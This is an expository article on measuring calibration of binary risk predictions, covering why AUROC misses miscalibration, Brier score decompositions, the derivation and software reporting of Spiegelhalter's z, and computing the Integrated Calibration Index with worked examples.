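# Spiegelhalter's z-statistic and the Integrated Calibration Index as measures of calibration for binary risk predictions

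## What calibration is and why the AUROC does not show it

A binary risk prediction is a probability assigned to a yes-or-no event, such as a stroke within ten years, a loan default, or a solar flare tomorrow. A single outcome almost never proves a prediction wrong, since someone with a predicted risk of 0.20 may have a stroke even if the prediction was right. An evaluator therefore has to look at many predictions together, and can then check their discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the predictions rank people who have the event above people who do not. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match how often events occur.

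*Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials* (Spiegelhalter, 1986) introduced a hypothesis test for calibration, now called Spiegelhalter's z. The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI), which Peter Austin and Ewout Steyerberg proposed in 2019, estimates how large the miscalibration is. Both are easier to understand once it is clear what the more familiar AUROC does not measure.

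### Discrimination and the AUROC

Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 people one of four predictions, and the outcomes are as follows. The expected number of events is the sum of the predictions.

| Prediction | People | Expected events | Observed events | Observed frequency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 400 | 20 | 24 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 60 | 66 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |
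| 0.80 | 100 | 80 | 77 | 0.77 |
| All | 1,000 | 260 | 267 | 0.267 |

The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of people with the event whose predictions exceed the threshold against the same share among people without the event. The area is the probability that a random person with the event received a higher prediction than a random person without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the predictions rank people no better than chance, and 1 means perfect ranking.

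Here 267 people have the event and 733 do not, which makes 195,711 pairs of one person with the event and one without. In 140,486 pairs the person with the event has the higher prediction, and in 36,239 the two predictions tie. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 158,605.5 / 195,711, or 0.81.

If we halve every prediction, the four groups get 0.025, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40, and the expected number of events falls from 260 to 130, against 267 observed. A hospital that relied on these predictions would plan for fewer than half the events that happened. The AUROC is still 0.81, because halving does not change the ranking within any of the 195,711 pairs.

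Any strictly increasing change to the predictions, meaning one that always gives the larger of two predictions the larger new value, leaves the AUROC unchanged. *proxymate* (2026), a paper on correcting proxy estimates, proves this in one line. If *h* is such a change, then *h(a)* > *h(b)* exactly when *a* > *b*, so the probability that a random person with the event outranks a random person without it stays the same. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) points out that the whole ROC curve is also unchanged, so it diagnoses discrimination only.

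The word "strictly" matters because if the model instead gave the two lowest groups the same prediction, say 0.10, their members would tie and the AUROC would drop to 0.76.

A high AUROC is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUROC was 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman's estimated risk would then exceed 1%, far below 10%, a commonly recommended threshold for advanced surgery. The original probabilities were also too low on average in these data, with 23% more malignancies than they predicted.

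A large comparison also shows that good AUROC and good calibration do not always go together. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on 30 datasets by AUROC and by the absolute value of Spiegelhalter's z. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, ranked in the better half on AUROC, yet the z test rejected its calibration in 96.7% of the 150 test sets. A model that gave everyone the base rate came last on AUROC and first on calibration. Recalibrating XGBoost's output cut the mean absolute z from 8.70 to 1.26 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.6%. However, z is one of several measures of calibration, and it tends to grow with the size of the test set when predictions are off. These figures are therefore much stronger evidence that XGBoost's raw probabilities were miscalibrated than of how large the miscalibration was.

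Wrong probabilities cause harm when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 0.20 or more. With the original predictions they treat 600 of the 1,000 people, including 243 of the 267 who will have the event. With the halved predictions they treat 300, including 177 of the 267. The 300 people who are no longer treated have an event rate of 22%, so under the doctors' rule they should have been treated.

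*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two real models with similar AUROCs but different calibration. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. In a validation on 2 million British patients, QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, and NICE Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the slightly higher AUROC would therefore lead to overtreatment.

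### Four levels of calibration

"Events occur as often as predicted" can mean several things, some much stricter than others. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted these meanings into four levels (mean, weak, moderate and strong) in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016).

Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event frequency. The average prediction for the 1,000 people is 0.260, close to the event frequency of 0.267, while the halved predictions average 0.130, which is far too low. The requirement is weak, because a model that predicts 0.267 for everybody meets it exactly and has an AUROC of 0.5.

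Weak calibration adds a requirement about spread. The analyst fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the prediction *p*, where the log odds, or logit, is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*):

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p)$$

The calibration slope is *b*, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk, while a slope above 1 means that they are too close to the overall event rate. The calibration intercept is the value of *a* when the model is refitted with *b* fixed at 1. Its ideal value is 0. A positive value means that the predictions are too low on average, and a negative value means that they are too high.

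The table's predictions have an intercept of about 0.05 and a slope of about 0.92. Halving the predictions changes these to about 1.08 and 1.17. The slope changes because halving a probability does not shift the log odds by a constant. Halving 0.80 divides the odds by six, while halving 0.05 divides them by about two, so the higher predictions end up closer together in log odds. The slope therefore does not measure whether predictions are overconfident (too far from 0.5) or underconfident (too close to it). After the halving, the three lower groups are overconfident even though the slope is above 1.

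Predicted risks can be both too high on average and too extreme. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that was developed on patients from 18 European and American centres and then checked on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the risks were too high on average, and the calibration slope was 0.63, so they were also too extreme.

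By "calibration", most people mean moderate calibration, which requires that among all people given risk *p*, a share *p* have the event, for every *p*. Analysts check it with a calibration curve, which plots estimated event frequency against predicted probability. Perfect calibration falls on the diagonal. For the 1,000 people, the curve is four points, (0.05, 0.06), (0.20, 0.22), (0.50, 0.50) and (0.80, 0.77). Most real models rarely give two people the same prediction, so the analyst has to group similar predictions or fit a smooth curve to the data, and the shape of the calibration curve depends partly on that choice.

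Weak calibration does not guarantee moderate calibration. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a logistic model that used the raw biomarker. On those same patients the calibration intercept was 0 and the calibration slope was 1, as they always are when a logistic model is evaluated on the data used to fit it by maximum likelihood. A smoothed calibration curve still showed the miscalibration.

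The fourth level, strong calibration, requires the predicted risk to match the event frequency for every combination of predictor values. Suppose the 200 people with a predicted risk of 0.50 include 100 smokers, of whom 70 have the event, and 100 non-smokers, of whom 30 have it. If smoking is one of the model's predictors, the predictions for this group are moderately but not strongly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues regard strong calibration as utopian because it requires the model to get every nonlinear effect and interaction right. With continuous predictors, nobody can check it, because there may be as many combinations of values as patients.

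They settle on moderate calibration because of how it affects treatment decisions. Suppose doctors treat everyone whose predicted risk is at least some threshold, chosen by how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. If the model is moderately calibrated, the event rate is at least the threshold among the people treated and below it among the rest. On average, using the model is therefore no worse than treating everybody or treating nobody, which weak calibration does not guarantee.

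### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the outcome coded 0 or 1:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. The original predictions for the 1,000 people score 0.142, the halved ones 0.173, and a constant prediction of 0.267 scores 0.196. Halving the predictions therefore worsens the Brier score, while the AUROC stays the same. But the Brier score also depends on discrimination, and calibration and discrimination are hard to separate in a single number.

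Dimitriadis and colleagues give an example from solar flare forecasting. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast and Trinity College Dublin's had similar Brier scores, 0.184 and 0.193. Splitting the scores into components shows that the Korean forecast was nearly calibrated but ranked days poorly, while the Dublin forecast ranked them better but was less well calibrated. Miscalibration added 0.007 to the Korean score and 0.034 to the Dublin score, and discrimination lowered them by 0.035 and 0.052.

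A Brier score above zero does not imply miscalibration either. If people truly have a risk of 0.5 and the model predicts 0.5, each person contributes 0.25 to the average whether or not they have the event, even though no prediction could be better. To judge calibration from a Brier score, we need to compare it with the score we would expect if the same predictions were calibrated. Spiegelhalter's z is based on this comparison.

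### Evidence of miscalibration and its size

A hypothesis test such as Spiegelhalter's z assesses whether the data contain evidence that the predictions are miscalibrated, while an estimate such as the ICI measures how far the predictions are from the truth. The ICI is the average absolute distance between the predictions and the calibration curve. For the 1,000 people, z is about 1.45, below the 1.96 at which the test would reject calibration at the 5% level, and the ICI is about 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

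The size of the miscalibration and the result of a test for it can change independently, because the test result also depends on the amount of data. If the predictions in the table are right, the total number of events will vary around 260 with a standard deviation of about 11.5, so the observed 267 is unremarkable. With 100,000 people in the same proportions, the predicted total would be 26,000 and the observed total 26,700. The standard deviation would be about 115, so the excess would be about six standard deviations, which chance does not plausibly explain. The average prediction is 0.7 percentage points too low in both cases.

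In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues warn that researchers with small samples sometimes present a nonsignificant result as proof of good calibration, and that a significant result in a very large study may reflect a trivial error. A p-value also does not show the direction or size of the miscalibration. The ICI estimates the size but not the direction, and the estimate is subject to sampling error.

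Spiegelhalter's test can also be nonsignificant when another measure gives evidence of miscalibration. *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis* (2026) describes a model for blood clots in elderly intensive-care patients. In the internal validation sample, Spiegelhalter's test gave a p-value of 0.856. The calibration intercept in the same patients was −0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.05, which excludes 0. An intercept of −0.19 means that the odds of a clot were roughly 17% lower than predicted. Whether an overestimate of that size matters depends on how many patients it pushes over a treatment threshold, which the p-value does not measure.

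## Computing Spiegelhalter's z-statistic

Spiegelhalter's z compares the Brier score with its expected value under calibration. Computing it requires only the predictions and outcomes, without sorting people into groups or fitting a curve.

### Where the test came from

In the 1986 paper, David Spiegelhalter argued that biostatisticians in clinical medicine should regard providing accurate probabilities of future events as a fundamental part of their job, and looked at two uses of such probabilities. The first was managing individual patients, where logistic regression or a similar method turns a patient's characteristics into a risk. Spiegelhalter showed how to judge these predictions by splitting a scoring rule (a formula, such as the Brier score, that grades a probability against the outcome) into components. The z-statistic belongs with this use because it comes from splitting the Brier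 score. The second use was clinical trials, where a program made predictions before and during a trial, partly from subjective opinion.

The idea of testing probabilities this way predates Spiegelhalter's statistic. In *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*, Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard (1978) studied computer-aided diagnosis of sudden, severe abdominal pain. They required that diagnoses claimed to be 90% certain be right nine times out of ten on average. They offered tests of that hypothesis, looking in particular for overconfident diagnoses and a tendency to diagnose common diseases too often. In R Documentation's *Validate Predicted Probabilities*, Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, credits the test based on the Brier score to Hilden, Habbema and Bjerregaard, and cites Spiegelhalter only as having discussed it. The manual for Stata's *brier*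 command instead credits Spiegelhalter with working out the mean and variance that the test uses.

### Deriving the statistic

Let *p* be a person's prediction and *y* the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The person adds (*y* − *p*)² to the sum behind the Brier score. Since *y* is 0 or 1, *y*² equals *y*, and the square can be rewritten:

$$(y-p)^2 = y - 2py + p^2 = (y-p)(1-2p) + p(1-p)$$

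The second step holds because (*y* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) expands to *y* − 2*py* − *p* + 2*p*², and adding *p* − *p*² gives *y* − 2*py* + *p*².

The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), depends only on the prediction. The outcome enters through the gap *y* − *p*, which is multiplied by the weight 1 − 2*p*. This weight is a person's squared error if the event happens, (1 − *p*)², minus their squared error if it does not, *p*². The weight is 0.9 at a prediction of 0.05 and negative above 0.5. At 0.5 it is zero, because the squared error is 0.25 either way.

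Assume the predictions are calibrated, so that a person with prediction *p* has the event with probability *p*. The outcome *y* then has mean *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the gap *y* − *p* has mean 0 and the same variance. The weight 1 − 2*p* is fixed once we know *p*, so the weighted gap also has mean 0. Weighting multiplies the variance by the square of the weight, which gives (1 − 2*p*)²*p*(1 − *p*).

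The expected Brier score under calibration is therefore the average of *p*(1 − *p*), and the observed score differs from it by the average weighted gap. If the outcomes are independent, the variances add up across people. Dividing the difference by its standard deviation gives z, and the factors of 1/*n* cancel:

$$z = \frac{\text{Brier} - \text{expected Brier}}{\text{SD of Brier}} = \frac{\sum_i (y_i-p_i)(1-2p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (1-2p_i)^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}}$$

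If the predictions are calibrated and the sample is large, z approximately follows the standard normal distribution. It then falls above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so a two-sided test at the 5% level rejects calibration for those values.

### A worked example

Each of the 1,000 people from the previous section had one of four predictions. Everyone with the same prediction has the same weight, so we can multiply each group's weight by its observed events minus its expected events.

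| Prediction | People | Observed minus expected events | Weight 1 − 2*p* | Part of numerator | Part of variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 400 | 24 − 20 = 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 15.39 |
| 0.20 | 300 | 66 − 60 = 6 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 |
| 0.50 | 200 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 100 | 77 − 80 = −3 | −0.6 | 1.8 | 5.76 |
| All | 1,000 | 7 | | 9.0 | 38.43 |

The variance in the first row, for instance, is 400 × 0.9² × 0.05 × 0.95 = 15.39. The statistic is 9.0/√38.43 = 9.0/6.20 = 1.45, with a two-sided p-value of about 0.15. On the scale of the Brier score, the same calculation is (0.142 − 0.133)/0.0062, the observed score minus the expected score, divided by the standard deviation.

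If we halve the predictions, the gaps become 14, 36, 50 and 37 events, and the weights become 0.95, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The numerator is 74.5, its variance is 36.41, and z is 12.3. The observed Brier score rises from 0.142 to 0.173, while the expected score falls from 0.133 to 0.098 because predictions closer to 0 imply that outcomes are easier to predict.

Some software pages mislabel the expected score. In calzone's *Spiegelhalter’s Z-test*, the documentation page of a Python package for measuring calibration, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) has the label "resolution/discrimination". Resolution is a component of a different split of the Brier score, which the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 and which Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, review. Murphy's split groups people by prediction and has three components:

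$$\text{Brier} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}$$

Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between a group's average prediction and its event frequency. Resolution is the mean squared distance between the groups' event frequencies and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency. For the 1,000 people, these are 0.0003, 0.0540 and 0.1957, and 0.0003 − 0.0540 + 0.1957 again gives 0.142.

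The resolution of 0.054 is much lower than the 0.133 in Spiegelhalter's split, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, whereas a higher average of *p*(1 − *p*) raises it. The average also cannot measure discrimination, because it is calculated without the outcomes. For example, a model that gives everybody 0.5 has the largest possible average, 0.25, and a resolution of zero.

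The first term in Spiegelhalter's split (0.009 here) also differs from Murphy's miscalibration component (0.0003). Murphy's component squares each gap, so it cannot be negative. Spiegelhalter's term does not square the gaps, so it can be positive or negative, and errors in different groups can cancel.

### What the sign means

If a group's true risk is 0.20, a prediction of 0.10 has an expected squared error of 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10² = 0.17, and so does a prediction of 0.30. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* makes the general point that a given error in the prediction raises the expected Brier score equally in either direction. But the score expected if the prediction were calibrated is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 for a prediction of 0.10 and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 for a prediction of 0.30. The low prediction's expected squared error is therefore 0.08 higher than calibration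 would imply, which raises z, and the high prediction's is 0.04 lower, which lowers z.

A person with true risk *q* and prediction *p* adds (*q* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) to the numerator on average. The weight 1 − 2*p* is positive for predictions below 0.5 and negative for those above it, so the contribution is positive when a prediction below 0.5 is too low or one above 0.5 is too high. In both cases the prediction is too far from 0.5, so a positive z indicates overconfident predictions and a negative z indicates underconfident ones.

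When all the predicted risks are below 0.5, as in most models of uncommon diseases, a prediction too far from 0.5 is too low, so a positive z means that the model underestimates risk. The halved predictions, none of which exceeds 0.40, are an example. The word "overconfident" does not fit their top group, whose prediction of 0.40 was closer to 0.5 than its event frequency of 0.77 was. The group still adds 7.4 to the numerator because its prediction was too low. When the true risk and the prediction lie on opposite sides of 0.5, it is safer to describe the prediction as too low or too high.

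When the predictions are mostly above 0.5, a positive z means that they are too high. Pawel and Held (2020), in *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies*, forecast whether repeating a published study would again give a statistically significant result. Their simplest model takes the original estimate at face value. If the original result was significant and the replication is at least as precise, this model gives a probability of 0.5 or more. In the psychology data, though, the replication effects were on average only about half as large as the original ones. The model's forecasts of success would therefore tend to be too high, which pushes z up when the forecasts are above 0.5.

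A positive z means predicted probabilities are too high only if they are above 0.5, but *Using Machine Learning to Evaluate the Value of Genetic Liabilities*, a study of hypertension, gives the rule without this condition.

A negative z means that the Brier score is lower than expected, but it doesn't mean that the predictions are better. Suppose the model had predicted risks of 0.10, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70 for the four groups. The Brier score would be 0.145 against an expected 0.170, and z would be −4.17. These predictions are worse than the original ones, which had a Brier score of 0.142. Their score is lower than expected only because they implied much more uncertainty about the outcomes than there was.

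### Assumptions

The derivation treats the predictions as fixed numbers, which is right when the model was developed on other data. Harrell's documentation therefore specifies outcomes that were not used to develop the predictions. On the development sample, fitting pulls z towards 0. Maximum likelihood fitting of an ordinary logistic model makes two sums zero on that sample, Σ(*y* − *p*) and Σ(*y* − *p*)logit(*p*). The weight 1 − 2*p* is approximately linear in logit(*p*) unless *p* is near 0 or 1, so the numerator of z is also near zero.

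Suppose 1,000 people each have one of the four true risks in the table, and these risks follow a logistic model with one predictor. If we fit that model and compute z on the same people, z has a standard deviation of about 0.17 instead of 1. The test would then almost never reject, and its p-value would mean very little.

The outcomes also have to be independent, given the predictions. Suppose a data-entry error lists each of the 1,000 people twice. The numerator doubles to 18.0 and the calculated variance doubles to 76.86, so z rises from 1.45 to 2.05 and the test rejects calibration, although the data contain no new information. The true variance of the numerator quadruples, because each person's two records always agree. Repeated records of the same patient cause the same problem, as do patients who share a cause of illness that the model doesn't include.

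Lai, Gross and Shen (2011), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, object that the test assumes independent predictions, whereas forecasters usually base each prediction on earlier outcomes. The objection seems too strong, because the derivation holds the predictions fixed and needs no assumption about how they relate to each other. Outcomes observed in sequence, such as rain on successive days, may also depend on one another, which is the harder problem.

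Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid solved this problem in 1993 for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. In their approach, as Lai and colleagues describe it, the null hypothesis is that each forecast equals the probability of the event given everything the forecaster knew beforehand, including past outcomes. Whatever has happened so far, the next gap *y* − *p* then has mean 0. A running sum of such gaps is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is always its current value. A central limit theorem for martingales then gives

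$$\frac{\sum_i \xi_i (y_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \xi_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)}} \;\to\; N(0,1)$$

Here ξ is a weight that the forecaster could have calculated before the outcome and that satisfies some regularity conditions. Choosing ξ = 1 − 2*p* gives Spiegelhalter's z. The usual formula and p-value are therefore valid for a daily rain forecast that uses yesterday's weather. On this argument, they are not valid for ten-year risks that a doctor updates every year, because each new prediction is made before the outcome of the last one is known.

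Setting the weight to ξ = 1 gives a different test, which compares the total number of events with the total expected. For the 1,000 people, this statistic is 7/11.5, or 0.61. Zhu and colleagues instead choose the weight according to the risk thresholds at which doctors would treat, because Spiegelhalter's z assesses calibration over the whole range of risk. The analyst describes the plausible thresholds with a probability distribution. A uniform distribution from 0 to 1 gives Spiegelhalter's z. A beta distribution with parameters 2 and 8, which is concentrated on low thresholds, moves the point where the weight changes sign from 0.5 to about 0.30.

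Sources disagree about which null hypothesis z tests. Stata's manual and Lai and colleagues define it as the hypothesis that each person's true risk equals their prediction. Zhu and colleagues require only moderate calibration, meaning that among people with the same prediction, the event occurs with that probability. The derivation needs only this weaker condition. If half of the 300 people with a prediction of 0.20 have a true risk of 0.10 and the other half 0.30, the expected number of events is still 60 and the average z is unchanged. A large z is therefore evidence against moderate calibration, but a z near 0 does not show that each person's prediction equals their true risk. Lai and colleagues consider the null hypothesis of perfect prediction an unrealistic benchmark that real forecasts will fail once the sample is large.

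The normal distribution of z is an approximation that needs enough expected events and non-events. In a simulation in calzone's documentation, the test rejected calibration at the 5% level in 4.9% of 10,000 sets of 1,000 calibrated predictions. The approximation is less reliable in very small samples, such as the five-case example in the documentation of MAPIE, another Python library. There, predictions of 0.1, 0.9, 0.21, 0.9 and 0.5 with outcomes of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 give z = −0.757.

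If those five predictions are calibrated, there is a 58% chance (0.9³ × 0.79) that every case except the one at 0.5 has its more likely outcome. In that event z is −0.757, the lowest value possible for these predictions, so the test can never find them underconfident.

### What software reports

Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, call z one of the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction. Zhu and colleagues report the view that z is unintuitive and that researchers use it less than the Hosmer-Lemeshow test or calibration plots. Both may be true, since the Hosmer-Lemeshow test is the standard choice in many statistical packages. Computing z takes only a few lines of code, but most analysts use a package. The packages differ mainly in the p-value.

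In R, the `val.prob` function in Harrell's rms package returns z as `S:z` and a two-sided p-value as `S:p`. For the 1,000 people these would be 1.45 and 0.15. If the analyst supplies a grouping variable, the function instead reports a chi-square statistic based on the Brier score, labelled `B ChiSq`. A chi-square statistic with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal one, so it has no sign to show the direction of the miscalibration.

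Stata's `brier` command prints z with a one-sided p-value, the probability of a value at least as high as the one observed. The manual's example uses a local pundit's predictions of victory in 20 basketball games. The Brier score is 0.1828, z is −0.6339, and the printed p-value is 0.7369, whereas the two-sided value would be 0.53. For the 1,000 people, Stata would print 0.07 where rms gives 0.15. The difference matters most when z is negative. For the underconfident predictions with z = −4.17, the one-sided p-value is above 0.999, which a reader could easily mistake for a sign of excellent calibration, while the two-sided value is 0.00003. It is therefore safer to calculate the two-sided p-value from z when using `brier`.

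calzone returns both z and a two-sided p-value. Its example has a z of 0.376 and a p-value of 0.707. The last formula on its documentation page lacks the square root in the denominator, and anyone who copied it would get 9.0/38.43 = 0.23 for the 1,000 people instead of 1.45. The code itself must take the square root, or the simulated rejection rate could not have come out at 4.9%.

MAPIE has separate functions for the statistic and its p-value. Running any p-value function on MAPIE's five cases shows which p-value it returns, since the two-sided value is 0.45 and the upper-tail value is 0.78.

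SAS has also included the test in its logistic regression procedure since version 9.4M6. It reports a chi-square statistic, which again does not show the sign of z. In one example from its documentation, the statistic is 0.0201 with a p-value of 0.8871, so z is either 0.14 or −0.14. The procedure lists the test among the goodness-of-fit tests for the model it has just fitted. Because fitting pulls z towards 0, a value this small is much weaker evidence of calibration than it would be in a validation sample.

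## Computing the Integrated Calibration Index

For the halved predictions, Spiegelhalter's z was 12.3, which is strong evidence of miscalibration but not a measure of its size. The ICI for the same predictions is 0.137, meaning that a person's predicted risk was on average 13.7 percentage points away from the event frequency among people with the same prediction. To compute the ICI, the analyst must first estimate the calibration curve, and most of the choices in the calculation concern that step.

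### The definition

Let *c(x)* be the height of the calibration curve at prediction *x*. Let *φ(x)* be the density of the predictions, which is high where many people's predictions lie. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics*, define the index as the distance between the curve and the diagonal, averaged with that density as the weight:

$$\text{ICI} = \int_0^1 |x - c(x)|\,\varphi(x)\,dx$$

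In a validation sample there is no need to estimate the density. Each of the *n* people contributes one prediction, so a plain average over people already gives common predictions more weight than rare ones:

$$\widehat{\text{ICI}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|p_i - \hat{c}(p_i)|$$

Here *ĉ* is the calibration curve estimated from the outcomes. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) distinguishes between the ICI computed from *ĉ* and the true ICI, which is the expected distance between a prediction and the true curve. Researchers can calculate the true ICI only in a simulation, where they know everyone's true risk.

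In the running example, the gaps between prediction and event frequency in the four groups are 0.01, 0.02, 0 and 0.03. If the group event frequencies are used as the calibration curve, the ICI is (400 × 0.01 + 300 × 0.02 + 200 × 0 + 100 × 0.03)/1,000 = 0.013. Halving the predictions changes the gaps to 0.035, 0.12, 0.25 and 0.37 and raises the ICI to 0.137.

Because of the weighting, the ICI depends on the population as well as the model. Suppose a second hospital sees the same event frequencies at the same four predictions, but has 100, 200, 300 and 400 people in the groups. The calibration curve is the same, but the ICI is 0.017 because more people are in the group with the largest gap. Austin and Steyerberg point out that this complicates comparisons between studies. They suggest recomputing one study's ICI with the other study's distribution of predictions if patient-level data are available.

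### Emax, Eavg, E50 and E90

The ICI grew out of Emax, an older measure by Harrell, which is the largest gap between the calibration curve and the diagonal. Harrell writes Emax(*a*, *b*) for the largest gap among predictions between *a* and *b*. The largest gap may occur at a prediction that almost nobody received, so one model can have a larger Emax than another even though its predictions are closer to the observed frequencies for most patients.

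Averaging the gaps wasn't a new idea in 2019 either. As Austin and Steyerberg acknowledge, Harrell had suggested it in one sentence of a textbook, and the rms package already computed the same quantity as the ICI under the name Eavg. It had not been described and evaluated in the peer-reviewed literature. Harrell's source code for `val.prob`, whose header is dated 1 June 1991, fits a smooth curve, reads its height at each person's prediction, and takes the mean, 90th percentile and maximum of the absolute gaps.

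Results from versions of rms before 4.5-1 are an exception. According to R Documentation, those versions calculated Eavg, E90 and Emax from the logistic calibration curve, which the calibration intercept and slope describe completely. Their Eavg can therefore miss any error that leaves the intercept at 0 and the slope at 1. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues in which the model used the raw biomarker instead of its logarithm, the old Eavg would have been 0.

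Austin and Steyerberg added E50, the median gap, which a small minority of badly predicted people hardly affects. E90, the 90th percentile, gives a limit that covers the large majority. For the running example the four measures are:

| Measure | Original predictions | Halved predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICI | 0.013 | 0.137 |
| E50 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| E90 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Emax | 0.03 | 0.37 |

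The 90th percentile here falls on the boundary between two groups, so R's `quantile` function, which interpolates, would give 0.021 and 0.262.

All four measures are in units of probability and are not scaled by the size of the risk. An ICI of 0.013 is small if predictions run from 0.05 to 0.80 and large if they run from 0.01 to 0.03. When the analyst supplies a grouping variable, `val.prob` also reports Eavg divided by the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictions. This ratio is 0.013/0.75, or about 0.02, for the original predictions and 0.137/0.375, or 0.37, for the halved ones.

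### The ICI and the expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts people into bins and averages the absolute differences between mean prediction and event frequency in each bin, weighted by bin size. In the running example, everyone in a group has the same prediction, so the ICI equals the ECE on those groups when the group event frequencies are used as the calibration curve.

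The ICI and a binned calibration error differ when predictions vary within a bin. A bin from 0.10 to 0.20 may contain predictions that are too low near 0.10 and too high near 0.20, and the two errors then partly cancel before the analyst takes the absolute value. The smooth curve used for the ICI keeps these errors separate if it is flexible enough to bend within the bin.

*Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, which describes a mortality model for Ontario, found the usual smoother too slow for its data. It instead divided people into 100 bins, averaged the absolute gap between predicted and observed risk with bins weighted by size, and presented the result as a metric comparable to the ICI. This metric is an ECE with 100 bins. The ECE and ICI will usually be close when the sample is large enough for smoothing to be slow.

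### Smoothing the outcomes

Without groups of identical predictions, the analyst has to smooth the outcomes. The whole calculation takes a few lines in R, with `y` for the outcomes and `p` for the predictions:

```
curve <- predict(loess(y ~ p))
gap   <- abs(p - curve)
mean(gap); median(gap); quantile(gap, 0.9); max(gap)
```

The first line fits the calibration curve and evaluates it at each person's predicted risk. The second computes the gap between each prediction and the curve, and the third computes the ICI, E50, E90 and Emax from these gaps.

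Loess, short for locally estimated scatterplot smoothing, fits a separate regression for each point on the curve. To find the height at a prediction of 0.20, it takes the 75% of people whose predictions are closest to 0.20 and gives each a weight of (1 − (*d*/*D*)³)³, where *d* is the person's distance from 0.20 and *D* is the distance of the farthest person in the group. Someone at half of *D* has a weight of 0.67, and someone at 90% of *D* has a weight of 0.02. Loess then fits a quadratic to these people's outcomes, coded 0 or 1, by weighted least squares, and its value at 0.20 is the height of the calibration curve there. The 75% and the quadratic are the defaults in R Documentation's *Local Polynomial Regression Fitting*, and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists them as the settings that Austin and Steyerberg used.

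R also has an older function, `lowess`, which fits local straight lines to the nearest two thirds of the data. By default it then repeats the fit with less weight on points far from the curve, to limit the influence of outliers. This can badly distort the curve when outcomes are binary. Suppose everyone has a risk of 0.05 and the first fit estimates it correctly. The median distance from the curve is then 0.05, and the second fit discards any point more than six times that distance, or 0.30, from the curve. Every event lies 0.95 away, so the second fit would ignore all the events and the curve would drop to 0. Harrell, like Austin and Steyerberg, switches off the repeated fits by setting `iter` to 0.

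On the running example, `lowess` with that setting gives an ICI of 0.0132 instead of 0.013. For predictions of 0.05 and 0.20, it returns the group frequencies exactly. At 0.50 and 0.80, it also uses data from neighbouring groups, which moves the curve from 0.500 to 0.498 and from 0.770 to 0.772.

A restricted cubic spline fits one regression over the whole range of predictions. The analyst chooses a few points in that range, called knots. Between neighboring knots the curve is a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join smoothly. As *Non-linear relationships in clinical research* explains, cubic pieces behave erratically beyond the outermost knots, so the restricted version uses straight lines there. For a calibration curve, the spline is used in a logistic regression, which keeps the curve between 0 and 1, whereas a loess curve can run below 0 or above 1 at the ends.

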